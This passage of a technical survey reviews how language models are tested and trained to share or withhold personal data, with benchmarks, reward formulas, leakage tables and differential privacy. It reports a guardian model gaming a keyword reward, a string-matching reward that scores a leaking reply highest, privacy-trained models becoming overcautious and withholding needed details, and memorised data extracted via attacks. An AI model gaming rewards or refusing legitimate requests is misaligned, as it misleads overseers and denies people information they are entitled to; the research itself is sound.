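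Some published collections of sensitive queries contain no such swapped cases. One is the privacy part of *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for financial AI. GPT-4.1 wrote short passages containing invented personal details, such as bank account and credit card numbers, each with a question about one of those details. An equivalent for the insurer would be a paragraph that gives Hilary Brandt's policy number, followed by a request for it. The correct response to all 3,000 items is to refuse, whether the model's instructions don't mention privacy, hint at it or state it explicitly.

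Of the eleven models that Hu and colleagues tested, o4-mini refused most readily, even when the instructions didn't mention privacy. A hint appeared to work better than an explicit instruction, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the models' awareness of context. The three models specialised for finance gave out the details with almost no resistance. Hu and colleagues think fine-tuning weakened the resistance these models once had. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include the general models they were built from, so the weakness may have been there from the start.

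This is a warning for the insurer, which also plans to fine-tune a general model on its own business. FinTrust has the same flaw as TrustLLM's privacy test, since it includes no questions that the model should answer.

A fixed list of questions also loses value as developers train models to handle it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustGen, a testing platform that generates new questions. One module gathers source material, for example with a program that browses the web. Another turns the material into test cases, and a third varies their context and wording so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. For insurance, the platform might find a news story about criminals who impersonate banks and turn it into several differently worded requests for a policy number. In the full set of tests, which covers more than privacy,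 some models were so cautious that they became less useful.

Queries written for testing can end up in training data. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) combined more than 55 public datasets into GuardSet, a collection of over 208,000 queries. They took 4,036 of the privacy queries used for training from TrustGen. They used GuardSet to train a "guardian", a separate model that reads a query, labels it harmful or harmless and explains why. The chat model receives this explanation with the query, so it can still answer if the guardian is wrong. A developer who trains on these queries can no longer treat a good score on TrustGen's privacy test as independent evidence.

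GuardSet labels all 4,036 privacy queries as harmful, as well as the 808 it uses for testing. Its harmless queries include school mathematics, trivia and computer code, but its privacy queries include no legitimate requests, such as a policyholder asking for her own policy number. Supervised fine-tuning on such data tended to make the guardian too cautious in general, which Huang and colleagues corrected with a round of reinforcement learning. The guardian then handled 95% of harmless and 86% of harmful test queries correctly. These results are averages over many subjects, so the guardian could still flag most legitimate requests that mention a policy number without lowering the averages much.

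### Real customers in invented requests

Masking real support chats can leave in facts such as Ruth's job and diagnosis. If the insurer then asks a language model for similar chats to make its examples more realistic, the new chats could repeat those facts.

In *DiRAFT*, Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026) measured how often such facts survive, using 1,357 masked client calls from their employer, the investment company Vanguard. These were facts like a client's plan to sell a particular bond in October to pay for a house. The researchers generated new calls in seven ways, and two reviewers compared 1,400 of them with the real calls without knowing which method had produced them. A third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers counted a match only when the calls shared a specific private fact, not just a topic or the name of a fund.

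In one method, the language model received the list of concepts from a single real call, in the order they came up, but none of the call's wording. Even so, 20% of the calls written by Claude Opus 4.6 and 23% of those by GPT-5.4-mini contained a client's confidential fact.

The method that Zhang and colleagues recommend pools the calls first. For every pair of concepts u and v, it counts how often v was the next new concept after u, and turns the counts into probabilities:

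M(u, v) = T(u, v) / Σ_w T(u, w)

T(u, v) is the number of times v came right after u, and the sum covers everything that came right after u. Suppose that in the insurer's calls, "refused claim" was followed by "appeal" 60 times, "refund" 30 times and "complaint" 10 times. The program would then move from a refused claim to an appeal with a probability of 60%, and would keep choosing steps this way until it had a complete plan for a new call. The language model is given only this plan and general instructions about things like tone and length.

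| How the new calls were planned | Calls with a confidential fact (Opus 4.6) | Calls with a confidential fact (GPT-5.4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| From the concepts of one real call | 20% | 23% |
| Always taking the most common next concept | 16% | 17% |
| Drawing from the three most common | 9% | 13% |
| Drawing from all, by probability | 2% | 2% |
| From a general description, without real calls | 1% | 1% |

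The last row shows roughly how often an invented call matches a real client by coincidence. With 100 calls per figure, the difference between 1% and 2% is not meaningful, but 20% is far above chance. Always choosing the most common next concept also uses pooled data, but it did badly, probably because it keeps producing the same few typical calls, which many real calls resemble.

Even if a general description is just as safe, the insurer can generate better calls by using real ones. When people compared pairs of calls written by Opus, they preferred those planned by probability to those from a general description about 75% of the time. But pooling doesn't guarantee privacy. If only one customer ever went from a refused claim to a school closure, the program could still pick that step. Zhang and colleagues also added one artificial call at a time to 100 real ones and checked how often its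 full sequence of concepts reappeared. The rate rose from 0.02% to 0.12% with their method, and from 0.02% to 0.83% when the model worked directly from the added call.

Checks of this kind are slow. Each reviewer needed about eight minutes per call, so two reviews of the first 1,200 calls took around 320 hours. Starting from an invented person such as Hilary Brandt avoids most of the problem, but an invented number can still match a real customer's. If the insurer has two million policies and draws ten-digit numbers at random, about one in 5,000 will belong to a real customer, or ten in a set of 50,000. Only the insurer can find these matches, by comparing the numbers with its own records.

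### Duplicates and wrong labels

Sullutrone and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing embeddings of their databases and deleting one of any pair with a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical. The insurer could filter its requests the same way, but only by comparing requests from the same kind of asker. The most useful examples are nearly identical requests that need different answers, such as "What is the number of policyholder Brandt?" from an assigned clerk and from a stranger. A filter that compares only the wording would delete one of them.

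A simple search can catch the worst labelling errors by checking that Hilary Brandt's number appears in the good answer to her own request and not in the good answer to the supposed bank. It can't detect whether a refusal confirms that she is a customer, so another model or a person has to read the answers. For GuardSet, GPT-4o mini checked whether each label agreed with its explanation, and people inspected samples. Huang and colleagues also found keyword matching insufficient. When they rewarded their guardian for using the expected words, it learned to label a query harmful while explaining why it was harmless.

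### Keeping each person on one side of the split

Finally, the insurer sets aside part of the data for testing. Suppose it picks 20% of the examples at random, and Hilary Brandt appears in three of them. If one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The model would then have trained on her name and perhaps her policy number, and it might answer the test example correctly only because it remembered her. The insurer should therefore assign people, not examples, to the training or test set before it writes any requests.

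Zhang and colleagues did this with their 846 investors, none of whom had calls on both sides of the split. Smirnov split the data by conversation before generating the new answers, which works if each person appears in only one conversation. Furukawa and Oprea's medical personas appear in several, so splitting by conversation would not have been enough for them.

With few personas, even a careful split leaves a weak test. Stolte and Fetzer's eight patient personas each account for about 50 of the 401 later conversations, so setting aside two would remove a quarter of the data from training and test only two ways of speaking. A split by person also can't show whether the model has merely learned the style of the program that wrote the requests. GuardSet's privacy tests use queries from two collections that it doesn't use for privacy training. The insurer could similarly have its own claims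 staff write the test requests.

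## Training a model to share the right details and withhold the rest

The insurer now has a set of invented requests about people such as Hilary Brandt. Each has a good answer, and many also have a bad one. The insurer can train its assistant to imitate the good answers, to favor them over the bad ones, or to write its own replies that score well.

### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers by making each one more likely. Suppose the claims clerk asks for Hilary's policy number, and the assistant gives it but adds that she has depression. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize this disclosure as any worse than an unusual greeting, because the training data contains no bad replies.

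Preference training supplies one. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of a good answer g and a bad answer b to the same request x. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(g | x) / π₀(g | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β scales the difference. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, doubling the probability of the reply without the diagnosis and halving that of the reply with it lowers the loss to 0.22. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can also fall while the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the bad one falls by a larger factor. The pairs must cover privacy, since small models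 trained on general ranked answers leaked more afterwards.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score replies, but no written answers. In a common version, the model writes several replies to each request, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. Training then makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. If four replies to the supposed bank earn 1, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.5, so training pushes the leaking reply down three times as hard as it pushes each of the others up. The model learns from its own mistakes, which may differ from the ones the insurer anticipated. It will also learn any trick it finds that earns a high reward without protecting anyone.

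### PrivacyMind, an early attempt on medical text

*PrivacyMind* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to fine-tune Llama 2 on medical questions and answers without teaching it to repeat personal details. The models are long outdated, but later work uses some of the same ideas.

One method adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each position k in a text, the penalty is

Σ P(w | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

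where the sum covers every token w that a tagging program marked as private anywhere in the training data. (A similar term covers pairs of tokens.) If "Brandt" is on that list, the model pays for giving it any probability at all, even in a letter to Hilary. Xiao and colleagues warn that this pushes the model towards other nouns and so distorts what it knows.

Another method puts an ordinary answer and a masked version of it into the same training example, with instructions that say which is which. The trained model writes both, and the system shows the user only the masked one. The researchers tried both orders. For the smaller Llama 2 model, trained on medical flashcards, they got these results:

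| Training method | Output tokens tagged as personal | Word overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.463 |
| Placeholders in the training text | 1.4% | 0.445 |
| Penalty on private tokens | 1.6% | 0.458 |
| DPO | 2.0% | 0.456 |
| Both versions, masked one first | 2.2% | 0.466 |
| Both versions, masked one last | 1.2% | 0.453 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to protect privacy without becoming less useful. Their flashcard results don't quite support that, because the most protective version lost a little overlap, and the one that gained overlap gave almost no protection. Putting the masked version first worked much better on a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote about names, e-mail addresses, home addresses and social security numbers. It cut the tagged share by 43% to 49%, depending on the type of detail, and overlap rose slightly.

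The tagged share is also a poor measure of leakage. The flashcards teach subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, so many of the tagged names probably belong to diseases, like Parkinson's, rather than patients. As in Smirnov's test, the same program marked the training data and scored the output, so the score doesn't count private details that the program failed to detect. When the masked version comes last, the model always writes the private details in full first, so anyone who can see its complete output can read them.

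### Scoring replies against lists

In 2025 the focus moved from keeping personal details out of all output to judging whether a disclosure fits its setting. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first prompted models to reason about this fit, called contextual integrity, before replying, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen that reasoning. A later thesis that includes this work, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), is based on the view that models already contain a good deal of information about what is private but need help applying it.

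Their method, CI-RL, gives each training example a list of strings that the reply should contain and a list of strings that it should not. A simple reward of this kind is

R = (share of required strings present) − (share of forbidden strings present)

A program can compute this instantly, without a human or a second model, but it checks only the wording. Suppose Hilary's employer pays for her policy, and its payroll office asks when her cover began. The required string is "1 March 2025", and the forbidden ones are "depression" and "psychotherapy".

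| Reply to the payroll office | Required found | Forbidden found | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Brandt's cover began on 1 March 2025, so we can't pay for the counselling for her low mood. | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Ms Brandt's cover began on March 1st, 2025. | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The reply that reveals her illness gets full marks, and the proper one gets nothing because it writes the date differently.

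In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found further problems in the 729 training examples, which GPT-4 had written. In 37 of them, a required string and a forbidden string were identical, or one contained the other. One example, about a hotel booking, both required and forbade "250 attendees". About a tenth of the forbidden strings had four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", so they could appear in harmless text.

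Even so, the method reduces leaks. Lan and colleagues report that the gains carry over to PrivacyLens, the test built from improper disclosures. Tamber and colleagues used the CI-RL data and reward to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. On their own test, the share of its messages that leaked something fell from 74.6% to 42.9%, but the share that left out something the recipient needed rose from 41.2% to 54.2%. Part of the reduction in leaks therefore came from the model sharing less information overall.

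### A reward that turns negative at the first leak

Language models can judge what a message reveals, whatever its wording. *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to create preference pairs from PrivacyLens situations. One model drafts a message, another checks it and a third revises it, and each step branches into several alternatives. Every final message gets a score, and each earlier step gets the average score of the final messages that came from it. Steps that score above a threshold become the good examples for DPO, and those below it become the bad ones.

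The score depends on s, the share of the sensitive items that the message reveals, and h, its helpfulness from 0 to 1:

- if s > 0, R = −min(sᵖ + h^q + b₁, 1)
- if s = 0, R = b₂ + (1 − b₂) h^q

The exponent p is below 1, so even small leaks lower the score sharply, and q is above 1, which favours very helpful messages. Cheng and colleagues tried b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.3, among other settings. With those values, and p = 0.5 and q = 2 chosen for illustration, a message that reveals one of four sensitive items scores −0.5 if it is useless and −1 if it is perfectly helpful. Because helpfulness lowers the score of a leaking message, the model can't gain by leaking a little to improve the message. Without a leak, a perfectly helpful message scores 1 and a useless one 0.3. Saying nothing therefore always scores higher than leaking, and a developer who sets b₂ too high will get a model that says little.

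With Mistral 7B, the trained system leaked in 11.4% of messages and scored 86.3% for helpfulness. The paper's headline improvement of 12.32 points is over a rival system in which untrained models filter the information (23.7% leaks, 86.9% helpfulness), not over the same model before training. The researchers compared results before and after training in six other arrangements of the chain. Average leakage fell from 6.5%–9.3% to 4.1%–7.3%, and helpfulness rose slightly in each arrangement. But when the researchers ran each task ten times, the trained systems still leaked at least once in 24% to 36% of tasks.

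Tamber and colleagues object to PrivacyLens's lists of sensitive items, which it obtained from an early 2024 model. In one situation, a woman asks her assistant to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The list marks her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant family history as sensitive. A model trained on this example would learn to withhold the details the clinic had asked for.

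### Asking people what counts as a leak

PrivacyAlign bases its standard on human judgments, but Tamber and colleagues used three large open models to generate the situations. Each model started from a random first name and generated a person, a story, a request to an assistant and a recipient. It also generated 5 to 10 stored memories and 3 to 14 tool results, such as e-mails and calendar entries, that mix private details with useful ones.

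The researchers then ran an assistant on each situation and kept only those in which it leaked. They also removed near-duplicates and capped any one subject at 25%, since all three models kept returning to health. For each remaining situation, the three models wrote candidate messages and judged one another's. The researchers kept a pair of messages if all three models found both sensible and agreed that at least one leaked, and if most of the models preferred the same message.

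This left 1,350 pairs, 1,150 for training and 200 for testing. The researchers recruited annotators online, and 599 people supplied 3,516 annotations. Each annotator read the story and the request, marked whether each message leaked something private or omitted something necessary, chose the better message and explained why. In one example, an aid worker asks the assistant to e-mail a logistics officer a list of the households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One message includes only those details. The other adds the children's arm measurements and other signs of malnutrition, and an annotator marked it as a leak because logistics doesn't require health data.

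Two annotators agreed on whether a message leaked 78.4% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For leaks, chance agreement is about 51%, so κ is 0.56, which is moderate. For omissions, annotators agreed 75.8% of the time, but κ is only 0.12. They marked just 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and two people who each marked that share at random would agree 72% of the time. The annotators also didn't see the tool results or memories, so they could often spot an omission only if the other message included the missing detail.

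### What the disagreement implies

An agreement rate of 78.4% could arise in two very different ways. Every message may have a correct label that each annotator finds 87.7% of the time, which gives an agreement rate of 0.877² + 0.123², or about 0.784. In that case, asking more people would reveal the correct label. Or everyone may agree on 57% of messages and split evenly on the other 43%. Asking more people then wouldn't settle the disputed messages, because they have no right answer, and a model trained on the majority view will regularly offend a large minority.

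The disagreement probably has more than one cause. Tamber and colleagues accept that norms may really differ between people, and they note that their annotators all spoke fluent English and don't represent users worldwide. Disagreement may also be higher in ordinary use, because the selection removed pairs on which the machine judges disagreed.

Because annotators disagree, the clear cases are the safest for a developer to train on. Almost nobody would want the insurer's assistant to give Hilary's diagnosis to a caller from a bank. Whether it may tell her husband that a letter has arrived depends on the couple, and asking Hilary would settle that better than taking a vote among annotators. The disagreement also limits what a test score can show, because a model that matched every majority label would have learned these annotators' habits along with any shared norm.

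### Training on the annotators' notes

To turn the annotations into a reward, Tamber and colleagues gave a judge model the task, the two annotated messages and all the annotators' notes on them. The judge then compares new messages for the same task. For example, because the notes include people's objections to the arm measurements, the judge can recognise the same leak in different words. The researchers instructed it to treat the notes as guidance, because annotators make mistakes and disagree.

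During training, the model writes four messages per task. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the improvement can't come from learning from a more capable model. It compares every pair of messages in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a message's reward is its average margin over the other three. A message less than half as long as the average annotated one loses up to 4 points, so that the model can't avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

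The researchers also tried a reward model that had learned from the annotations beforehand but didn't receive the notes for the task at hand. To score the results, they had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read the messages together with the human notes. A message is "clean" if it neither leaks nor omits anything:

| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
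| Trained with CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained with a learned reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Trained with the notes | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Trained with CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained with a learned reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Trained with the notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

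When trained with the notes, Nemotron leaked about half as often and omitted slightly less. Qwen also leaked far less, but it omitted more than before. The learned reward model used to train Nemotron predicted people's preferences with 83% accuracy, but Nemotron omitted more when trained with it than with the notes. The reward model had been trained on leaks and preferences but not on omissions, so Nemotron could score well by withholding information.

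Two thirds of the best small model's messages still had a fault. The model leaks almost as rarely as GPT-5.5 but leaves out details it should share nearly three times as often, which suggests that it has learned to withhold information faster than it has learned to tell which details to share.

A privacy instruction might be enough for a developer with a strong model. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) cites *CIMemories*' conclusion that such instructions make models share everything or nothing. Tamber and colleagues found better results for large models. An instruction lowered GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% without increasing omissions, though Claude Opus 4.7 omitted more with one. Qwen3-4B leaked in 63% of messages with or without the instruction, so small models have more to gain from training.

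The gains partly carried over to tests the models hadn't trained on. Nemotron's leak rate on PrivacyLens fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, its violation rate on CIMemories fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, and its helpfulness improved slightly on both. The two Qwen models' PrivacyLens leak rates fell by only about two points. These figures are less certain because they depend on labels from language models. The researchers had to regenerate the CIMemories labels with GPT-5.5, which questionably labeled getting sober as something an employee should share in a performance review.

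### A harder test with shared assistants

The released Nemotron model did much worse on a later benchmark, *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026). It contains 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share an assistant that has to make a decision, such as whether a patient can leave hospital. Written rules determine the right decision and therefore which facts are relevant. This avoids some of the disagreement over norms, and human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the relevance labels.

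An inappropriate fact counts as a violation if the assistant includes it in its notes for the decision in at least one of three runs. Completeness is the share of the necessary facts the assistant gathers. With a single assistant and a strong privacy instruction, the PrivacyAlign model had a violation rate of 76.2% and a completeness of 75.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, had a violation rate of 24.8% and a completeness of 97.0%.

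Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly because it is small. Their main comparison uses far larger general models and leaves out the Nemotron model it was built from, so the result doesn't show whether the privacy training helped or hurt. The task also differs from the training, because PrivacyAlign rewards a discreet final message, while PiSAs checks the notes made beforehand, where a model may write down a private fact that it later leaves out of the message. Both projects come largely from the company ServiceNow and share two researchers, so the test is unlikely to be biased against PrivacyAlign. The insurer therefore has reason to test a privacy-trained model on the insurer's own tasks before relying on a published score.

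PiSAs also shows which facts are hard to withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). It included 35.7% of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical appointment that makes a colleague unavailable at ten, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't. Privacy training data should therefore contain many examples where a useful fact and a private one appear in the same sentence.

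Changing the system around the model also reduced completeness. When each colleague had a separate assistant that had to ask the others for information, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate fell to 9.2%, but its completeness fell to 53.9%.

### Learning who may see what

Companies often have written rules about exactly who may see a record. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow such rules by imitation alone. In the paper's invented company, an employee's data is open to that employee, their supervisor and the personnel department. The training set consists of 30,897 correct answers that various models gave in an earlier study, three quarters of which include the reasoning. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

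They tested the models on 10,500 questions about newly generated employees. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 55.3% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary permitted requests | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Requests from a supervisor | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| Improper requests | 14.5% | 56.7% |
| Improper requests with a deceptive prompt | 0.9% | 33.9% |
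| General reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 76.9% | 67.6% |
| School mathematics | 89.3% | 86.0% |

The model became far better at refusing improper requests and still answered almost all ordinary ones. Results for supervisors fell slightly, and fell further with a larger Qwen model, from 98.8% to 84.5%. General reasoning fell by nine points, a large loss for an assistant that is also used for other tasks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest switching on the added weights only where access rules matter.

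The trained model still mishandled more than 40% of improper requests. When the rules are this clear, the insurer would do better to have its database check the clerk's permissions and keep forbidden records out of the model's context. Training is more useful when the same document contains both facts the model may share and facts it must withhold.

Fazlija and colleagues also prove a limit that no training can remove, because some private facts can be guessed from permitted ones. If a fact has G possible values and the best guess from permitted information is right with probability p, an attacker's advantage over random guessing is at least

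(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means always right. Suppose a billing clerk may see that Hilary claimed for psychotherapy but not why. If there are ten possible diagnoses and the commonest one accounts for 60% of such claims, the clerk's advantage is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.56, even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

### Steering the model without retraining it

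A developer can also alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, without changing its weights. In *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads that matter for a behaviour, they replaced one head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed.

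For privacy, the contrasting prompts both made the model the manager of a database of personal details, but only one of them imposed a strict privacy policy. The researchers recorded how the important heads responded to each. In use, they shift a head's output from its usual range without the policy to its usual range with it. For a single number x, the shift is

x′ = σ₁ (x − μ₀) / σ₀ + μ₁

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and spread without the policy, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those with it. If a value averages 2 with a spread of 1 without the policy, and 5 with a spread of 0.5 with it, a value of 3 becomes 5.5. The model then behaves more as if it had read the policy.

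On TrustLLM's 280 privacy questions, steering raised Qwen2-7B's refusal rate from 37.1% to 93.9%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. Llama 2 13B already refused every question, so steering couldn't raise its rate. All of these questions are improper requests, so the 93.9% doesn't measure how often the steered model would refuse to give Hilary her own policy number.

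In the same experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a small set of examples meant to correct three other faults, including refusing harmless requests. Its refusal rate on the privacy questions dropped from 100% to 36.4%. A model that learns to refuse less may stop refusing where it should, so the insurer's training data needs examples of improper requests as well as legitimate ones.

Steering avoids that side effect, and a developer can vary its strength or switch it off. The insurer could apply it to anonymous callers and turn it off once Hilary has signed in. It would help less with the claims clerk, who needs Hilary's policy number but not her diagnosis, because steering towards refusal in general makes the model more likely to withhold both.

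## Limiting what a model can learn about a person

Training a model to withhold details changes its replies but can leave the memorised details in its weights. Suppose the insurer's model has learned Ruth's account number from her support chat, and the insurer then trains it to refuse callers who ask for account numbers. Training can lower the loss just by making replies begin with a refusal, because a reply that starts that way rarely goes on to give the number. Training therefore does little to change the weights that complete "account 3048", and a prompt that makes the model begin its reply differently may still produce the number. The attack on ChatGPT exploited a similar gap, recovering passages that the model almost never completed when prompted normally. A developer can instead try to keep the number out of the weights, or remove it afterwards.

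### Cleaning the text

The simplest way to keep a detail out of the weights is to scrub it from the training text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, compared scrubbing with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on human rights cases, Enron e-mails and reviews of health clinics. In one attack, they let the model write freely and collected the personal details it produced. In another, they took a training sentence with a masked detail and had the model choose the right one from a list of candidates. They excluded details that the original GPT-2 already produced. For the large GPT-2 model and the human rights cases, the results were:

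| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training details recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the output details that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right choice from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

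The zeros for scrubbing understate the leakage, as in Smirnov's test, because the same software removed the details and searched for them in the output. Lukas and colleagues cite recall on clinical records of 97% for names but only 80% for care unit numbers, and in the earlier test on medical and legal chats, scrubbing left many locations in plain text. The membership score of 0.82 shows that scrubbing also did little to hide whose case was in the training data.

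Phone calls are harder to scrub than written text. *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts* (Zhang, Paling and colleagues, 2024) describes how the phone software company Dialpad adapted a Google scrubbing service. The service missed words that callers spelled out, so if Ruth spelled her surname, "P-E-L-L-O-W" would stay in the transcript. It also missed numbers when the transcription software transcribed "four" as "for". The researchers added patterns for spelled words, digit sequences and usernames, plus a dictionary of customers' and companies' names. They switched off the categories for dates, times, gender and ethnic group because these raised too many false alarms, so those indirect identifiers could remain.

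Human annotators then looked for personal information the scrubber had missed and scored its risk from 0 to 5. A missed name or card number scored 5, and a company or city 2 or 3. The scrubber most often missed products and organisations, which counted only if they were closely tied to a speaker. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned transcripts did about as well as popular commercial models on four of the company's tasks. That is encouraging for an insurer, but measuring any performance lost to scrubbing would require comparing this model with the same model trained on the raw calls.

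Removing duplicates also helps, since models memorise repeated text more readily. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect by planting e-mail addresses and phone numbers from Ai4Privacy records in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, on the same 50 details, varying how often each occurred, then prompted it with the text that had preceded each one. The model reproduced none of the details when they occurred once, 36% when they occurred five times and 90% when they occurred ten times.

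Ordinary deduplication removes copies of a document but leaves details that are repeated across different documents. If Ruth contacts her insurer ten times about one refund, her account number may appear in ten different chats. The insurer would have to limit how many chats per customer go in the training data, or mask the account number in all but one of them.

### Other people's data

How easily one person's details can be extracted from a model also depends on which other people's data is in the training set. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses, each once, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They made ten versions of the data, the first with 10% of the addresses and each later one adding another 10%. When prompted with 25,000 random web snippets, the model trained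 on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them produced 283. The addresses in the first tenth became up to about 7.5 times as easy to extract as others were added, although those people's own data had not changed. Some of the increase may come from better guessing, because the model also learns the company's address format from the added addresses.

A model can also begin to reveal an address long after training on it. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the extracted addresses. Later text with overlapping words usually triggered it, such as a mention of another person with the same first name. When they removed such text and repeated that stretch of training, 167 of 177 addresses were no longer extractable. An insurer that tests its model for leaks and then updates it with new customers' chats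 therefore has to test the old customers' details again.

### Never asking for the identifying words

Scrubbing deletes details that a model may need to understand the rest of the text. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, leave the details in but never train the model to predict them. They work with BERT-like models, which learn by filling in hidden words and which hospitals use mainly to classify records. Normally a program chooses which words to hide at random. In their method, the program first lists identifying words and never hides them, so the model uses them only as context for predicting other words.

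Tagging software finds the direct identifiers. To find indirect ones, the program lists every word that appears in only one patient's records. A word like "vertebra" is listed if only one patient's records contain it, even though it isn't private in itself. A stricter setting also lists words that only two patients share. Boutet and colleagues report that this approach gives good privacy with little loss of usefulness on medical and legal texts, and that protecting direct identifiers alone is not enough.

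A chat model predicts the next token instead of filling gaps, but a developer could apply the same idea by leaving the listed tokens out of the loss, as supervised fine-tuning usually does with the user's words. Storing Ruth's account number would then not directly reduce the loss. The model might still store some of the number, since Furukawa and Oprea recovered a few users' questions from a model trained only on the replies. A list of single words would also miss combinations. "Caretaker" and "lithium" may each occur in several customers' chats while only Ruth's contains both. The method can list phrases too, but a phrase would miss these two words when they appear apart.

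### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to find the personal details. It limits how much any one record, whatever its content, can affect the trained model. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

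An outcome could be that the finished model gives Ruth's phone number in reply to a certain prompt. Suppose that a model trained without the charity's page would do so with a probability of one in a million, by guessing. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee allows the following probabilities for a model trained with the page:

| ε | e^ε | Highest probability with the page |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
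| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, and the real probability may be much lower. δ allows for a small extra probability, so the guarantee means little unless δ is tiny.

The usual way to train under such a guarantee is called DP-SGD. Each training step works like this:

1. The program draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient g, a list of numbers that describes how the record would change the weights.
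3. If the length of g exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to C. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size B before adjusting the weights.

The resulting change is

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Ruth's chat might have a gradient of length 20, because the model can't predict her account number. If the clipping limit C is 1, clipping shortens the gradient to length 1, and the noise hides much of what remains. The model can still learn a polite greeting, because it occurs in thousands of chats whose gradients point in a similar direction and add up to far more than the noise. The program calculates ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a record is in a batch.

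Noor and colleagues tested how much of the protection comes from clipping and how much from noise. They fine-tuned four small models on data with repeated contact details, using ε = 5 for the private versions. The table gives the share of details that the models reproduced:

| Model | Occurrences of each detail | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
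| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
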